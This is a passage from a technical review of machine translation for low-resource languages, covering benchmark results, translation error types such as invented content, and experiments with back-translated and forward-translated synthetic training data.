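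Bansal and colleagues called a translation usable if it scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, and borderline if it passed only one threshold. Every large language in the collection had at least one usable system in each direction. The results were much worse for the roughly 20 "priority" languages, many of them African, which aid organisations had asked for most. About half had a usable system into English, but only Khmer and Lingala had one from English. Dinka, Kanuri, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Fulfulde and Eritrean Tigrinya had no usable system in either direction.

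Even the two successes, Khmer and Lingala, are doubtful. Khmer does not put spaces between words, so the team scored it by characters, which tends to inflate the result. Microsoft scored 65.6 into Lingala, almost 20 points above any other system, but only 52.2 from Lingala into English, although scores are usually higher into English. This is possibly because Microsoft's system had trained on the Lingala sentences in TICO-19, which have been public since 2020. Bansal and colleagues suspect similar contamination for some large languages with extremely high scores.

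The thresholds may also be too strict for some languages. Bansal and colleagues took their BLEU threshold from Google's documentation, which says translations scoring 20 to 29 have a clear gist but major grammatical errors. Llama's larger model scored 20.0 on the Basque documents, yet Luu and colleagues found only one grammatical error in the 13 documents they read. BLEU scores tend to be low for languages with many word endings, such as Basque. After a limited check with human raters on translations into English, Bansal and colleagues thought they might lower the BLEU threshold in future.

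In 2020 more than half of the collection's languages had no service, but by 2025 at least one company covered every language tested. Quality has not improved as steadily. Microsoft's translations from English got worse in almost every language between 2023 and 2025, then mostly recovered in 2026. Its score for Pashto went from 46.6 to 37.8 to 39.5. Google's score from Somali into English fell from 57.5 to 37.1 and then rose to 59.4. In 2026 Google's scores slipped for all the larger languages, though a loss of a point or two may only mean that the system now words things differently from the reference translation. The result of a single test can therefore be badly out of date within a year or two.

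The general AI models matched the translation services in large languages but mostly trailed them in small ones. Gemini was usable for translating 13 priority languages into English, compared with 12 each for Google's and Microsoft's translation services, 10 for GPT-5.4 and six for Claude. The test is a little unfair to Gemini and Claude, since Bansal and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheap and fast versions. The gains on M-GATE suggest the companies' strongest models would do better.

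### Reading a language and writing it

Translations from English into Nepali and Amharic scored about 20 to 30 points lower than translations from those languages into English. Part of that difference may come from the metric, chrF++, because its scores are not strictly comparable between target languages. Meta's Omnilingual MT project offers better evidence because it measured reading and writing separately for more than 1,500 languages and also collected human ratings.

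Alastruey and colleagues translated the Bible test into English and scored the output with MetricX to count the languages their systems could translate from. They converted each score to the five-point human scale, using a curve fitted to human ratings. They set the pass mark at an average of 2.5, which roughly means that most sentences keep their core meaning. NLLB, from 2022, passed in 221 languages, and the two new systems passed in 440 and 416. But at a stricter mark of 3.5, which the team calls good, each of the three systems passed in about 130 languages.

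To test writing, the team had the systems translate the same verses from English. Omnilingual MT stayed above near-random quality for about 1,200 languages, while every other system fell to that level after the best 300 to 400. The team's term "non-trivial" quality therefore means little more than better than random. The scores also don't measure grammar or naturalness, so 1,200 is not the number of languages the system writes acceptably.

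The table shows where the gains are on BOUQuET, which has more varied text. It compares chrF++ scores for the best new model and NLLB, with languages grouped by how much parallel data they have.

| Resource level | Into English: Omnilingual MT | Into English: NLLB | From English: Omnilingual MT | From English: NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 65.1 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 62.9 |
| Mid | 53.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
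| Low | 38.7 | 32.1 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Extremely low | 27.6 | 25.5 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Zero | 21.6 | 22.7 | 12.6 | 13.2 |

The new model gained about six points in both directions for low-resource languages, and much less for languages with even less data. It is slightly worse than NLLB at translating into languages with over a million sentence pairs. The team takes NLLB's good results in this direction as a sign that developers of newer systems, itself included, still put too little effort into translating into diverse languages.

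Human raters compared Omnilingual MT with its strongest competitor in 57 translation directions, and Omnilingual MT did better in 44. The competitors averaged 2.69 out of 5 when translating from a smaller language into a larger one, but only 1.61 from a larger into a smaller one. Omnilingual MT averaged 3.26 and 2.99, narrowing the gap from about 1.1 points to 0.3. This is good evidence of progress, though the averages leave out some of the worst directions and the ratings mostly measure whether the meaning is preserved. In three of the directions included in the averages, among them Spanish to Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico, most translations by both systems received the lowest possible score.

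The difficulty of machine translation depends mostly on the language the system has to write, and less on the source language. When researchers replaced English as the source with a larger language spoken nearby, such as Spanish for Basque or for Mexican languages, the quality of translation into the smaller language stayed about the same on average.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that the two skills need different remedies. The team took 20 languages that the model handled badly and either trained it further on sentence pairs in those languages or showed it similar pairs as it translated. Further training raised the chrF++ score for writing from 24.1 to 28.9 but lowered the score for reading from 29.9 to 29.0. Showing the model similar pairs raised reading to 36.2 and writing only to 26.8. A system that reads a language badly probably lacks mainly vocabulary, which a few relevant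 examples can supply. Writing the language also requires grammar, which the system has to learn through training.

### Weaker cases

Moore, Owusu and colleagues (2026), in *Nsanku*, tested 19 general AI models on 43 languages of Ghana, 42 of which had never appeared in a major multilingual translation test. They used Bible verses paired with English and averaged BLEU and chrF into a single score. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 26.9, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 24.9 and GPT-4.1 with 23.2. The best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K2, scored 20.9. No model did both well and evenly across the languages, so a model with a good average may still translate a particular language poorly. Testing finished in January 2026, and all of these models now have successors.

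Even these low scores may overstate how well the models translate. Siwu, which has few speakers, scored higher than Twi, the best-resourced language in the group. Moore and colleagues attribute this partly to the quality of the Bible translations, but they also warn that some models may have been trained on the test verses. Gemini's scores may be a sign of this, because its BLEU of 24.6 was close to its chrF of 29.2, whereas the Basque systems above had a chrF far higher than their BLEU. Moore and colleagues interpret the small gap as balanced accuracy, but a model that reproduced some verses word for word and translated the rest badly would show the same pattern.

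In the Americas, systems are weak even when translating out of Indigenous languages, normally the easier direction. *Translation or Recitation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) collects published results from many languages, including those of a 2025 contest on translation into Spanish, where the average BLEU score was 6.0. Quechua, with 125,000 training pairs, scored 8.8; Wixárika, with 9,000, scored 3.7; and Wayuunaiki, spoken in Colombia and Venezuela, scored 2.2 with 59,000. The team also trained a system on just 10,000 pairs each for Finnish, Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Hindi, and these averaged 16.3 into English. The number of pairs is therefore not the whole problem. The system had been pretrained on text in the five large languages, but on little or none in the American languages.

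Chen and colleagues also tested a program that does no translating of its own. For each test sentence, it finds the most similar sentence in the training data and returns that sentence's translation. For Wayuunaiki, this scored 23.9 on chrF++, almost twice the 12.6 of the contest's systems. Across all the languages, the copying program's score explained 58 percent of the variation in published results, while the number of training pairs explained almost none. Akkadian, a dead language of ancient Mesopotamia, has a BLEU score of 44 largely because its surviving texts are repetitive. Comparing scores between small languages is therefore close to meaningless unless one knows how much each test resembles its training data.

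The newest general models may handle languages of the Americas better than these figures suggest. On *M-GATE*, Claude's score for Guaraní rose from 0.47 with Opus 4.5 to 0.70 with Fable 5, and its score for Quechua rose from 0.56 to 0.63. GPT-5.5 scored 0.74 for Guaraní and 0.64 for Quechua.

Recipes are a harder test than scripture or news, because they are full of words for local plants and tools. *ELR-1000* (Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,060 recipes in ten languages, recorded by nearly 400 people in eastern India, mostly rural women. Six AI models translated a sample into English, two stronger models judged the translations, and people checked some of the judgements. With a basic prompt, most translations were unusable. Khortha and Sadri came out better than the rest, while most models failed almost completely on Bodo, Ho, Kaman Mishmi, Mundari and Santhali. When the prompt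 also described the language and its speakers, gave examples and set out guidelines, every model improved, and one model from the French company Mistral rose from 1 out of 5 to at least 4. The sample had only three recipes per language, so the ranking of languages is shaky, but the effect of the extra information was large and appeared in every model.

Some languages have no translation scores. About half of Namibian households mainly speak a variety of Oshiwambo, which Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator do not offer. Large AI models can write text that looks like Oshiwambo, but *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), which announces a 600-item test, reports that nobody has measured how good it is. In one respect this is worse than a low score, which would at least warn users.

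### Kinds of error and their causes

The most dangerous error is invented content, because a reader who does not know the source language cannot notice it. Joshi and colleagues call it "fluent falsehood". In their test, Gemini turned a star fruit and fish curry into bamboo shoot and fish, and added a cutting board and a gas stove that were not in the original. Models replaced the silkworms in Bodo recipes with mushrooms or ordinary meat. When a translation model cannot interpret the source, it predicts each word mainly based on the words it has already written, which in a recipe make common ingredients more likely.

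The same thing happens with single rare words. *Seemingly Random AI Translations for Māori*, a post on a language learners' forum, describes two AI translations of a sentence about kings and beggars walking in the desert. An AI reading tool translated *pīnono*, "beggars", as "dancers". ChatGPT chose "nobles", which fits with kings but is almost the opposite of the right meaning. The post is an anecdote and doesn't name the version of either tool, but the mistake is typical.

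Some mistranslations come from similar words in a larger neighbouring language. Several models translated *jhingi*, a gourd, as prawns or shrimp, probably because the Hindi word for prawn is *jhinga*.

Models also leave things out. Gemini's translation of the curry recipe omitted the mortar and pestle, and the small Llama left out material four times in the 13 Basque documents. A model can drop a word it can't translate and still produce a plausible sentence, so the omission isn't visible in the output. Translators can at least spot a source word left untranslated. The Māori system that Keegan and Cairns built, for example, wrote "excavating" in the middle of a Māori sentence because it had no translation for the word.

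Wrong endings are a smaller problem in Basque than one might expect from its grammar. Only three of the small Llama's 25 errors and one of the larger model's 12 were grammatical. Both models' errors were mainly in meaning and word choice. There seems to be no published count of errors in Māori particles. The choice between *a* and *o* is a likely weak spot, since a sentence with the wrong one still looks normal.

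Macrons are easier to check. The sentence containing "excavating" read *Ka tahuri rātau i maha nga toki no nga excavating ai ratou*, with four macrons missing (*ngā* twice, *nō* and *rātou*). A reader can still recover the words here, but without its macron *tauā* ("war party") becomes *taua* ("that"). Keegan and Cairns traced the fault to training text with missing macrons, and recommended using a program to restore them before training. This takes little work compared with finding more text.

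The same sentence also mixes dialects, since *rātau* and *rātou* are regional forms of one pronoun, "they". A system trained on text from many regions won't necessarily keep to one form. Systems can also fail to recognise regional forms. The 2018 system left *kōua*, a variant of *kōrua* ("you two"), untranslated, probably because it was rare in the training text. A system can also write in the wrong variety altogether. When Bansal and colleagues asked for Kurmanji, the most widely spoken form of Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote every sentence in Sorani, another form with its own standard and usually a different script.

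Machine translation systems tend to translate idioms literally because idioms are rare but the words in them are common, so the systems mostly learn the words' ordinary meanings. Keegan and Cairns found a Māori sentence that lost part of its intent when translated word for word into English. Standard tests contain few idioms, so developers have little reason to fix this. Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had five native speakers in each of 15 languages rate seven AI models' translations of idioms, puns and cultural terms, but such ratings are expensive and rare for small languages.

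Translation systems trained mostly on the Bible take most of their style from it and sometimes repeat whole sentences. In *Fixing Rogue Memorization in Many-to-One Multilingual Translators of Extremely-Low-Resource Languages*, Cavalin, Domingues and colleagues (2024) trained systems on the New Testament to translate 39 Indigenous languages spoken in Brazil into English, keeping the Gospel of Matthew for testing. Given a verse in Apalaí in which a mother asks that her two sons sit beside Jesus in his kingdom, one system produced a verse from Luke about foxes having dens and birds having nests. For a verse in Nheengatu about a head on a platter, it produced a line from Mark about a body thrown out of a vineyard. Both outputs were in perfect English because the system had memorised them from its training text.

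Training on many languages at once caused this. Each English verse appeared in the data up to 39 times, once for every language, while each source sentence appeared once. Memorising the English was the easiest way for the network to reduce its training errors, and it memorised more as the team added languages. A system trained on ten related languages seemed better, with an average BLEU of 12.3 against 9.5 for systems trained on one language each, but the spread of its scores had nearly doubled. Matthew shares many passages with Mark and Luke, so a recited verse was occasionally almost identical to the right answer and earned a very high score, while the other recited verses were worthless.

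When Cavalin and colleagues used ten different English Bibles for the ten related languages, instead of repeating the same English, the memorisation almost disappeared and the translations were no worse. Alastruey and colleagues suspect that similar repetition caused the drop in reading scores after further training on their 20 difficult languages, since much of that training text also paired the same English sentences with multiple languages.

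## Machine-made sentence pairs that train translation systems

Many developers who work on small languages now train on machine-made sentence pairs. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), on Google's openly available translation models, lists 30 additional languages for which the company made synthetic pairs with English, including Basque, Hawaiian and Samoan but not Māori. How much such pairs help depends heavily on which half of each pair was written by machine. A system that translates well from Basque but badly into it can still help train one that translates well into Basque, provided it is used only to translate from Basque.

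### Which half the machine writes

Suppose a developer wants to translate from English into Basque and has plenty of Basque text without translations. Back-translation turns that text into training pairs in four steps:

1. Take a sentence that a Basque speaker wrote.
2. Translate it into English with an existing system. The English may be clumsy or partly wrong.
3. Make the machine's English the input and the original Basque the output.
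4. Train the new system on these pairs, along with any pairs that people translated.

Forward translation starts from English text instead:

1. Take a sentence that an English speaker wrote.
2. Translate it into Basque with an existing system.
3. Make the original English the input and the machine's Basque the output.
4. Train the new system on these pairs.

An English-to-Basque system trains on sentence pairs by adjusting its weights to lower the negative log-probability of the Basque sentence given the English one, which makes that Basque sentence more probable. In back-translation, the Basque is native and a machine wrote the English. Flaws in the English only make the task harder, because the system has to produce a good sentence from a poor one. In forward translation, a machine wrote the Basque, so the system learns to reproduce any wrong endings it contains.

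*Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) makes the same point about errors. According to the paper, there is no clear theoretical reason why forward translation should make a system more fluent, though the extra pairs could teach it new subject matter. The paper cites a 2018 comparison in which forward translation helped, but much less than back-translation.

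In *The ADAPT System Description for the IWSLT 2018 Basque to English Translation*, Poncelas, Way and Sarasola (2018) give examples of how machine-translated Basque differs from human Basque. They took about a million sentence pairs, mostly subtitles, and had a system translate the English half into Basque again.

| English | Basque by a person | Basque by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| keep her steady, now | *ez dadila mugitu* ("it shall not move") | *eutsi gogor* ("hold tight") |
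| do I need to be there? | *joan behar dut?* ("do I have to go?") | *hor egon behar dut?* ("do I have to be there?") |
| a suicide? | *nor zen?* ("who was it?") | *suizidioa?* ("a suicide?") |

The human version, *ez dadila mugitu*, turns an order into a wish that something should not move, using *dadila*, a verb form for wishes and indirect commands. The machine version is closer to the English and uses the verb *eutsi*, "hold". Both are good Basque, though they suit different situations.

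Poncelas and colleagues were building a system to translate from Basque into English, so they used machine-translated Basque as the training input, a method called back-translation. Adding the machine-made pairs raised BLEU from 13.2 to 14.3, and only one of the team's six measures got slightly worse. The team thinks the pairs helped partly because they were literal. Subtitlers often translate freely, and a system that trains on *nor zen?* paired with "a suicide?" learns a wrong translation of an everyday question.

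Using the same pairs to train a system that translates English into Basque would be forward translation. The system would learn to translate "keep her steady" as *eutsi gogor*, and it would probably see *dadila* less often than it would in text by Basque speakers. Few of its sentences would be wrong as a result, but over millions of pairs it would learn a Basque that stays close to English phrasing and uses forms that English lacks less often.

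### The same text used both ways

Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, compared the two methods under controlled conditions. They started with a Llama model of only 3 billion weights, 1,000 sentence pairs, and 40,000 untranslated sentences in English and another 40,000 in a smaller language, either Odia (from eastern India) or Swahili. One version used forward translation with the model as its own teacher. For three rounds, the model translated the sentences and then trained on its own translations as the output. Another version used the model's translations as the input and the original sentences as the output. A third version continued pretraining on the untranslated text and then trained on the pairs. The table gives chrF++ scores.

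| Training | English to Odia | English to Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 36.8 |
| 1,000 pairs | 25.1 | 39.1 |
| 10,000 pairs | 40.9 | 45.3 |
| Continued pretraining, then 1,000 pairs | 34.2 | 39.3 |
| The model's own translations as output | 0.5 | 32.6 |
| Back-translation with 1,000 pairs | 45.4 | 49.1 |

After three rounds of training on its own output, the model produced translations into Odia of which 99 percent contained no Odia script, and most were in English. The first translations were already poor, and each later round of training treated them as correct. The xCOMET metric, which does not check the language of a text, scored these outputs between 30 and 42, compared with 20 for the untrained model.

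The comparison is a little unfair to this version, because it had at most one example pair in each prompt and never trained on the 1,000 pairs. But back-translation without any pairs still scored 19.4 into Odia, compared with 36.2 with 100 pairs and 41.3 with 1,000. These three scores come from a setting that needs less computation, in which the model picked its words partly at random when it wrote the synthetic input. The 45.4 in the table comes from beam search, in which the model develops five candidate translations at once and keeps the best. The quality of the synthetic half therefore matters even when it is only the input.

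The first 20,000 untranslated sentences in each language produced most of the improvement. They raised the xCOMET score for translation into Odia from 42 to 61, while 40,000 sentences gave 66 and 80,000 gave 68. One Odia corpus gave better results than another, even on a test drawn from the other corpus (by 0.6 to 2.5 points), so Bathla and colleagues conclude that clean text matters at least as much as familiar subject matter. General web text helped translation into Odia, but one web collection made translation into English worse than training on the 1,000 pairs alone.

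Three annotators then ranked translations of 110 sentences into Odia and 110 into Sanskrit without knowing which system had produced them. All three put back-translation first in both languages. Its lead in Odia was narrow, with an average rank of 1.70 against 1.84 for the model trained on ten times as many pairs. Results from such a small model may not hold for larger ones, and a stronger model might well train on its own translations without getting worse.

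Forty thousand good sentences is a modest requirement, but many of the languages whose only long text is the Bible don't meet it. Māori easily does, since Keegan and Cairns had 300,000 Māori–English pairs in 2018.

### Native Basque documents, machine-made English

Luu and colleagues trained a small Llama model only on native Basque documents paired with English translations by a larger Llama model. They removed phrases such as "Here is the translation" that the larger model had added at the start of some translations.

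The team filtered the pairs only by length. The Basque documents had about 0.9 words for every English word. The team kept a pair if neither text had more than one and a half times as many words as the other, or more than twice as many if either text was short. This removed 2,439 documents, about 1 percent of the total.

The small model produced better Basque than the large model that had made its training data, both on single FLORES sentences and on whole documents. This was possible because the large model generated only the English side of the training pairs, a language it handles well, and Basque speakers wrote the Basque side.

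Training on more documents improved the scores, though the gain from 150,000 to 200,000 was mostly small. The team also tried adding direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The model translated 50,000 English documents into Basque, and the team trained it to prefer the native Basque text over its own translation. This made almost no difference. BLEU on the documents fell from 36.7 to 36.4, and the 13 documents that the team read closely contained one major mistranslation, up from none.

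Luu and colleagues suspect that the model leaves some English untranslated because the supposedly Basque corpus contained English passages, which they had missed when they checked a random sample. Back-translation uses the corpus text as the target output, so English passages in it teach the system to sometimes copy English instead of translating it.

Back-translation is therefore only as good as the text it starts from. This matters for Māori, where the text has missing macrons, mixed spellings and mislabelled web pages. Even a perfect translation into English would leave these faults in place, because the system learns to write Māori from the original text. A developer with limited money would probably do better to clean the Māori text first than to pay for a stronger model to translate it.

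### Omnilingual MT's pipeline

Alastruey and colleagues made synthetic pairs for about 2,000 languages, too many to check by hand. Most of their data comes from back-translating web pages and PDF files. To cover more topics, they also translated English educational texts into the smaller languages. This is forward translation for a system that translates into those languages, though the team calls the whole collection "backtranslated".

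The pipeline first splits the text into segments. A model estimates how likely a line break is at each point, and the pipeline cuts wherever the probability is above a cut-off. A lower cut-off gives sentences and a higher one gives paragraphs. Simple rules then split any sentence that is still too long.

Next, the language identification program GlotLID, which covers 1,880 languages, predicts the language of each piece of text and gives a confidence score. Text with very low scores was often web code or nonsense. But small languages are harder to identify, so a single cut-off would discard good text in small languages or admit junk in large ones. The team set a separate cut-off for each language, using Bible verses whose language was already known.

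NLLB then translates some of the text in the 200 languages it covers. A Llama model that the team trained translates text in all the languages, including those NLLB doesn't cover. For most small languages, the sentence pairs it learned from were Bible verses, so it has to translate web pages in those languages after training mainly on scripture.

The last stage checks the translations. The pipeline takes an encoder's lists of numbers for the original and the translation, u and v, and computes their cosine similarity:

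similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity score is close to 1 when the encoder treats the two texts as having the same meaning. The pipeline also uses simpler signals, such as the share of distinct characters in a text, to catch repetitive translations and ones that copy the original.

To decide how strict the filter should be, the team measured the similarity of matching Bible verses, which had a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It tested three cut-offs: μ − σ (loose), μ (medium) and μ + σ (strict). For each cut-off it trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights and tested it on FLORES+. These are some of the chrF++ scores, with languages grouped by how much text they have:

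| Synthetic data | English into low-resource | English into very-low-resource | Very-low-resource into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.98 | 19.97 | 38.21 |
| Loose filter | 20.32 | 23.60 | 40.93 |
| Medium filter | 20.82 | 24.34 | 41.29 |
| Strict filter | 20.73 | 24.08 | 40.98 |

Adding synthetic data mattered far more than filtering it strictly. For very-low-resource languages, even the loosest filter gave a gain of 3.6 points, and the best cut-off added only 0.7 more. The strict filter did slightly worse than the medium one, presumably because it discarded useful pairs. The strict filter was the best choice only for high-resource languages, which have plenty of pairs.

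In the second experiment, the team varied the share of synthetic text in each training batch.

| Share of synthetic text | English into low | English into very low | Low into English | Very low into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.98 | 19.97 | 35.71 | 38.21 |
| 5% | 18.41 | 21.10 | 37.53 | 39.67 |
| 10% | 18.84 | 21.30 | 37.83 | 40.05 |
| 20% | 19.25 | 21.13 | 38.31 | 41.11 |
| 50% | 20.13 | 20.72 | 38.95 | 40.82 |
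| 75% | 21.16 | 21.16 | 39.31 | 39.88 |

Alastruey and colleagues advise a synthetic share of 10 or 20 percent of the training text for lower-resource languages. That advice fits only the very-low-resource group. In the low-resource group, scores rose with each increase in the synthetic share up to 75 percent, both into and from English, as they did for larger languages. In the very-low-resource group, scores for translation into English peaked at 20 percent and then fell by 1.2 points. Scores for translation from English levelled off at 5 percent, and later differences were within 0.6 points, too small to support a precise recommendation.

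A likely reason is that the machine's translations are worst in the smallest languages, so beyond a certain point they displace better text. FLORES+ also has only a few dozen varieties with so little data and omits most of the 1,300 languages the recommendation is meant for. The two experiments share a baseline, but the first reaches 24.3 for very-low-resource languages and the second never passes 21.3. Something besides the share of synthetic text must have differed between them, so scores are comparable only within each table.

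### When a stronger system does the writing

Forward translation makes more sense when the system that writes the small language is much better than the one in training. De Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o translate the English version of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates, into seven languages, including Basque, Scottish Gaelic and Somali. This gave them at least 2 million sentence pairs per language for about $5,000 in all. They trained a small translation model from scratch on these pairs and also used them to train existing models further. These are the chrF scores for translation from English on FLORES+:

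| System | Basque | Scottish Gaelic | Georgian | Somali | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, synthetic pairs only | 53.0 | 51.1 | 49.5 | 45.1 | 51.7 |
| OPUS-MT, before | 55.0 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 60.1 |
| OPUS-MT, after | 55.7 | 52.1 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 57.0 |
| NLLB, before | 52.1 | 49.9 | 48.3 | 45.9 | 54.4 |
| NLLB, after | 56.3 | 51.8 | 52.8 | 46.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 53.2 | 51.8 | 46.8 | 60.9 |

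OPUS-MT is a family of free translation models, most of them for a single pair of languages. The small model has about 60 million weights, yet it beat NLLB, which has 1.3 billion, in Basque, Scottish Gaelic and Georgian. For Basque, going from 10 to 50 percent of the sentence pairs raised the score by 8.7 points, and adding the other half raised it by another 1.4.

The extra training lowered OPUS-MT's scores for Ukrainian and Macedonian, where it had already learned from plenty of real pairs. De Gibert and colleagues conclude that the fewer resources a language has, the more noise it tolerates, and they recommend volume over perfection when the alternative is no data. Their OPUS-MT results fit this conclusion fairly well, but their NLLB results do not. NLLB gained least in Somali (0.2 points, which could be due to chance) and Scottish Gaelic, two of the languages with the noisiest synthetic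 text.

GPT-4o's own score is also close to the upper limit for systems trained on its translations. In six of the seven languages, none of them scored higher than GPT-4o, and in Georgian only NLLB did, by a point. Luu and colleagues' Basque model, which learned from native text, easily beat its teacher. The two studies differ in many other ways, but these results are what one would expect if a model trained on forward translations can learn little Basque that its teacher doesn't already write.

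The team also compared its synthetic Basque pairs with HPLT, a collection of web pairs. A model trained on HPLT scored 54.6, one trained on the synthetic pairs 53.0, and one trained on both 56.2, so the synthetic pairs added something the web pairs lacked. All these scores may overstate the benefit of forward translation because FLORES+, like the synthetic Basque, was translated from English. Nobody compared the trained systems on text written by Basque speakers, and human raters judged only the training data.

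The method can also help languages with much less data, at least by the same kind of measure. In *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026), Dhawan, Grant and colleagues worked on translation from Spanish into Aymara, Guaraní and Quechua. They trained mBART, an older multilingual model, on the collected pairs from a 2023 contest and on Spanish image captions that NLLB had translated into Aymara and Guaraní. The addition for Quechua was smaller.

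| Target language | Collected pairs | Synthetic pairs added | chrF++ without them | chrF++ with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara | 6,531 | 29,000 | 26.85 | 30.82 |
| Guaraní | 26,032 | 27,051 | 42.00 | 44.00 |
| Quechua | 154,008 | 9,643 | 37.12 | 37.83 |

The gain shrank as the number of collected pairs grew and the share of synthetic pairs fell. The captions may have helped because they were short, regardless of the quality of NLLB's Aymara. The Spanish sentences averaged 20 words in the collected Aymara data and 11 in the test, and adding the captions lowered the training average to 14. A model trained on shorter sentences should do better on a test of short sentences. Dhawan and colleagues used only automatic scores, so it is unknown whether an Aymara speaker would notice any improvement.

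The cost of generating sentence pairs varies widely. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026), on six varieties of Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, reports spending about $2,400 on four large runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Putting a few example translations in the prompt raised BLEU from German into Romansh by 3.2 points. Letting the model reason first raised it by only 0.5, so reasoning was switched off to save money.

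### Sentences made from grammar books

Linguists have written grammars of many languages that have neither a usable body of text nor a translation system. Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, tried to turn such grammars into sentence pairs for three languages: Kalamang, from Indonesia; Tuatschin, a variety of Romansh; and Mandan, from North Dakota. Their software extracted example sentences with English translations, grammatical rules and a word list, though the Mandan word list came from a separate dictionary because the grammar had none. Gemini 2.5 Flash then replaced one word in an example and adjusted the endings according to the rules. From the Kalamang for "They hugged the scared woman" it made sentences about a good woman, a slow woman and a "not-good" woman.

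Gemini wrote a new English version along with each new sentence, so both halves of each pair were partly machine-made. The team then trained Gemini on these pairs to translate into English. They tested every combination of four types of word to replace, two ways of presenting the grammar and four quantities of data, for 32 runs per language and 96 in all. They compared the results with Gemini trained only on the 750 to 900 real examples from each book.

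| Language | chrF++, real examples only | chrF++, average of 32 runs | chrF++, best run | Runs that beat the real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang | 12.7 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 75% |
| Tuatschin | 26.4 | 25.4 | 31.7 | 59% |
| Mandan | 13.1 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 16% |

The averages are a better guide than the best runs, because the highest of 32 scores is partly luck. On average, synthetic sentences helped Kalamang a little, made little difference to Tuatschin and harmed Mandan. Even for Kalamang, the best run scored well below the 27.8 that Gemini reached when given the relevant sections of the grammar as it translated.

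With 20 synthetic sentences for each real Mandan example, every run scored lower than training on the real examples alone, and the model began to write grammatical annotations instead of translations. Some of this came from the books, which print a word-by-word analysis under each example. For the Mandan phrase meaning "my land", the model wrote "1sg.poss-pro land", using the linguists' abbreviation for a first-person possessive pronoun. Some synthetic Mandan sentences also combined endings that cannot go together, and one had the English translation "I (acting on you) sneeze".

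The best models also invented content. The Kalamang sentence for "That tooth of yours is bad" became "All the lobsters are dead". In Mandan, a description of thick, tall trees became a story about someone climbing a river bank and setting off on a journey. Ravikumar and colleagues say that in Kalamang this happens mainly when the text contains words unfamiliar to the model. Swapping single words into a few hundred examples cannot supply much of the missing vocabulary. In Tuatschin, the model translated *zarcladur*, "June", as "weeder", because the month's name comes from the verb for weeding. The team judged its translation systems not good enough to use without checks by the communities, so it did not release them.

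### When the pairs help, and what filters miss

Together, these experiments favour back-translation when an existing system can translate tolerably well from the language and speakers have written at least tens of thousands of clean sentences in it. Adding a few hundred human-made pairs greatly improves the results. Forward translation is the fallback when there is too little native text, or when a much stronger system is available to translate into the language. Developers then rely on filters to remove the worst pairs, but the common filters work poorly for the languages where they are most needed.

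A similarity filter can fail completely in a language its encoder was not trained on. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) describes 24,999 English sentences that a language model translated into Kokborok, a language of northeastern India, for about $7. The encoder LaBSE gave the pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. When the researchers read a sample, even pairs that scored between 0.04 and 0.15 were acceptable translations. LaBSE was not trained on Kokborok, so its scores meant little, and the researchers kept every pair. A cut-off would have removed good translations without reliably catching bad ones.

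Where an estimator covers the language, filtering helps modestly. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) used three quality-estimation models to select from 135 million synthetic sentence pairs across 19 African language pairs. Translation models tended to score best on the estimator used to select their training data, as happened with both SSA-COMET and MetricX. A combination of estimators improved MetricX scores by 9.6 percent but chrF++ scores by only 0.7 percent. Some of the larger gain therefore probably comes from training on pairs that match MetricX's biases, although chrF++ could also be missing real improvements.

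Estimators can also score translations too highly. COMETKiwi, a quality-estimation relative of COMET, put more than 85 percent of the sentences in each language of the synthetic Europarl into its top quality bands. When three Basque speakers rated 100 of the Basque sentences, only about 40 percent fell in the good range (above 60 out of 100), and roughly 30 percent scored below 40. The estimator's scores correlated only moderately with the speakers' ratings (0.43), so a stricter cut-off would have removed many good sentences along with the bad.

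Language identification cannot catch a fluent sentence on the wrong subject if it is in the right language. Instead of translating the debate it was given, GPT-4o sometimes wrote, in the target language, that its training data ran to October 2023. This happened about 9,000 times in Georgian and 4,000 times in Ukrainian. De Gibert and colleagues could delete these sentences because they all contained "2023", but invented sentences usually have no such marker.

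Filters also tend to keep literal translations over free ones. An encoder comparing "keep her steady" with the two Basque versions would probably rate *eutsi gogor* closer in meaning than *ez dadila mugitu*, and would almost certainly reject *nor zen?* as a translation of "a suicide?". Rejecting *nor zen?* is right because it teaches a wrong meaning, but the same rule also removes free translations that people wrote in good Basque and keeps the machine's closer copy of the English.

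## Language models trained on machine-translated text

A developer who trains a translation system can use machine-made text only as input, where its faults do little harm. This isn't possible when pretraining a language model, because the model learns to predict every token of its training text. A model pretrained on machine-translated Basque learns to write machine-translated Basque. Developers accept this because machine translation takes little computing time. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a small version of NLLB to translate about 100 billion tokens of English web text into each of nine languages, which took no more than a week per language on a single processor.

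### What a model picks up from translations

Translated text has a smaller vocabulary than native text, partly because of how translation systems choose words. Suppose Basque writers call a hospital *ospitale* seven times out of ten and *erietxe* ("house of the sick") the other three. A system that always picks the more probable word writes *ospitale* every time, and a language model trained on its output may never encounter *erietxe*.

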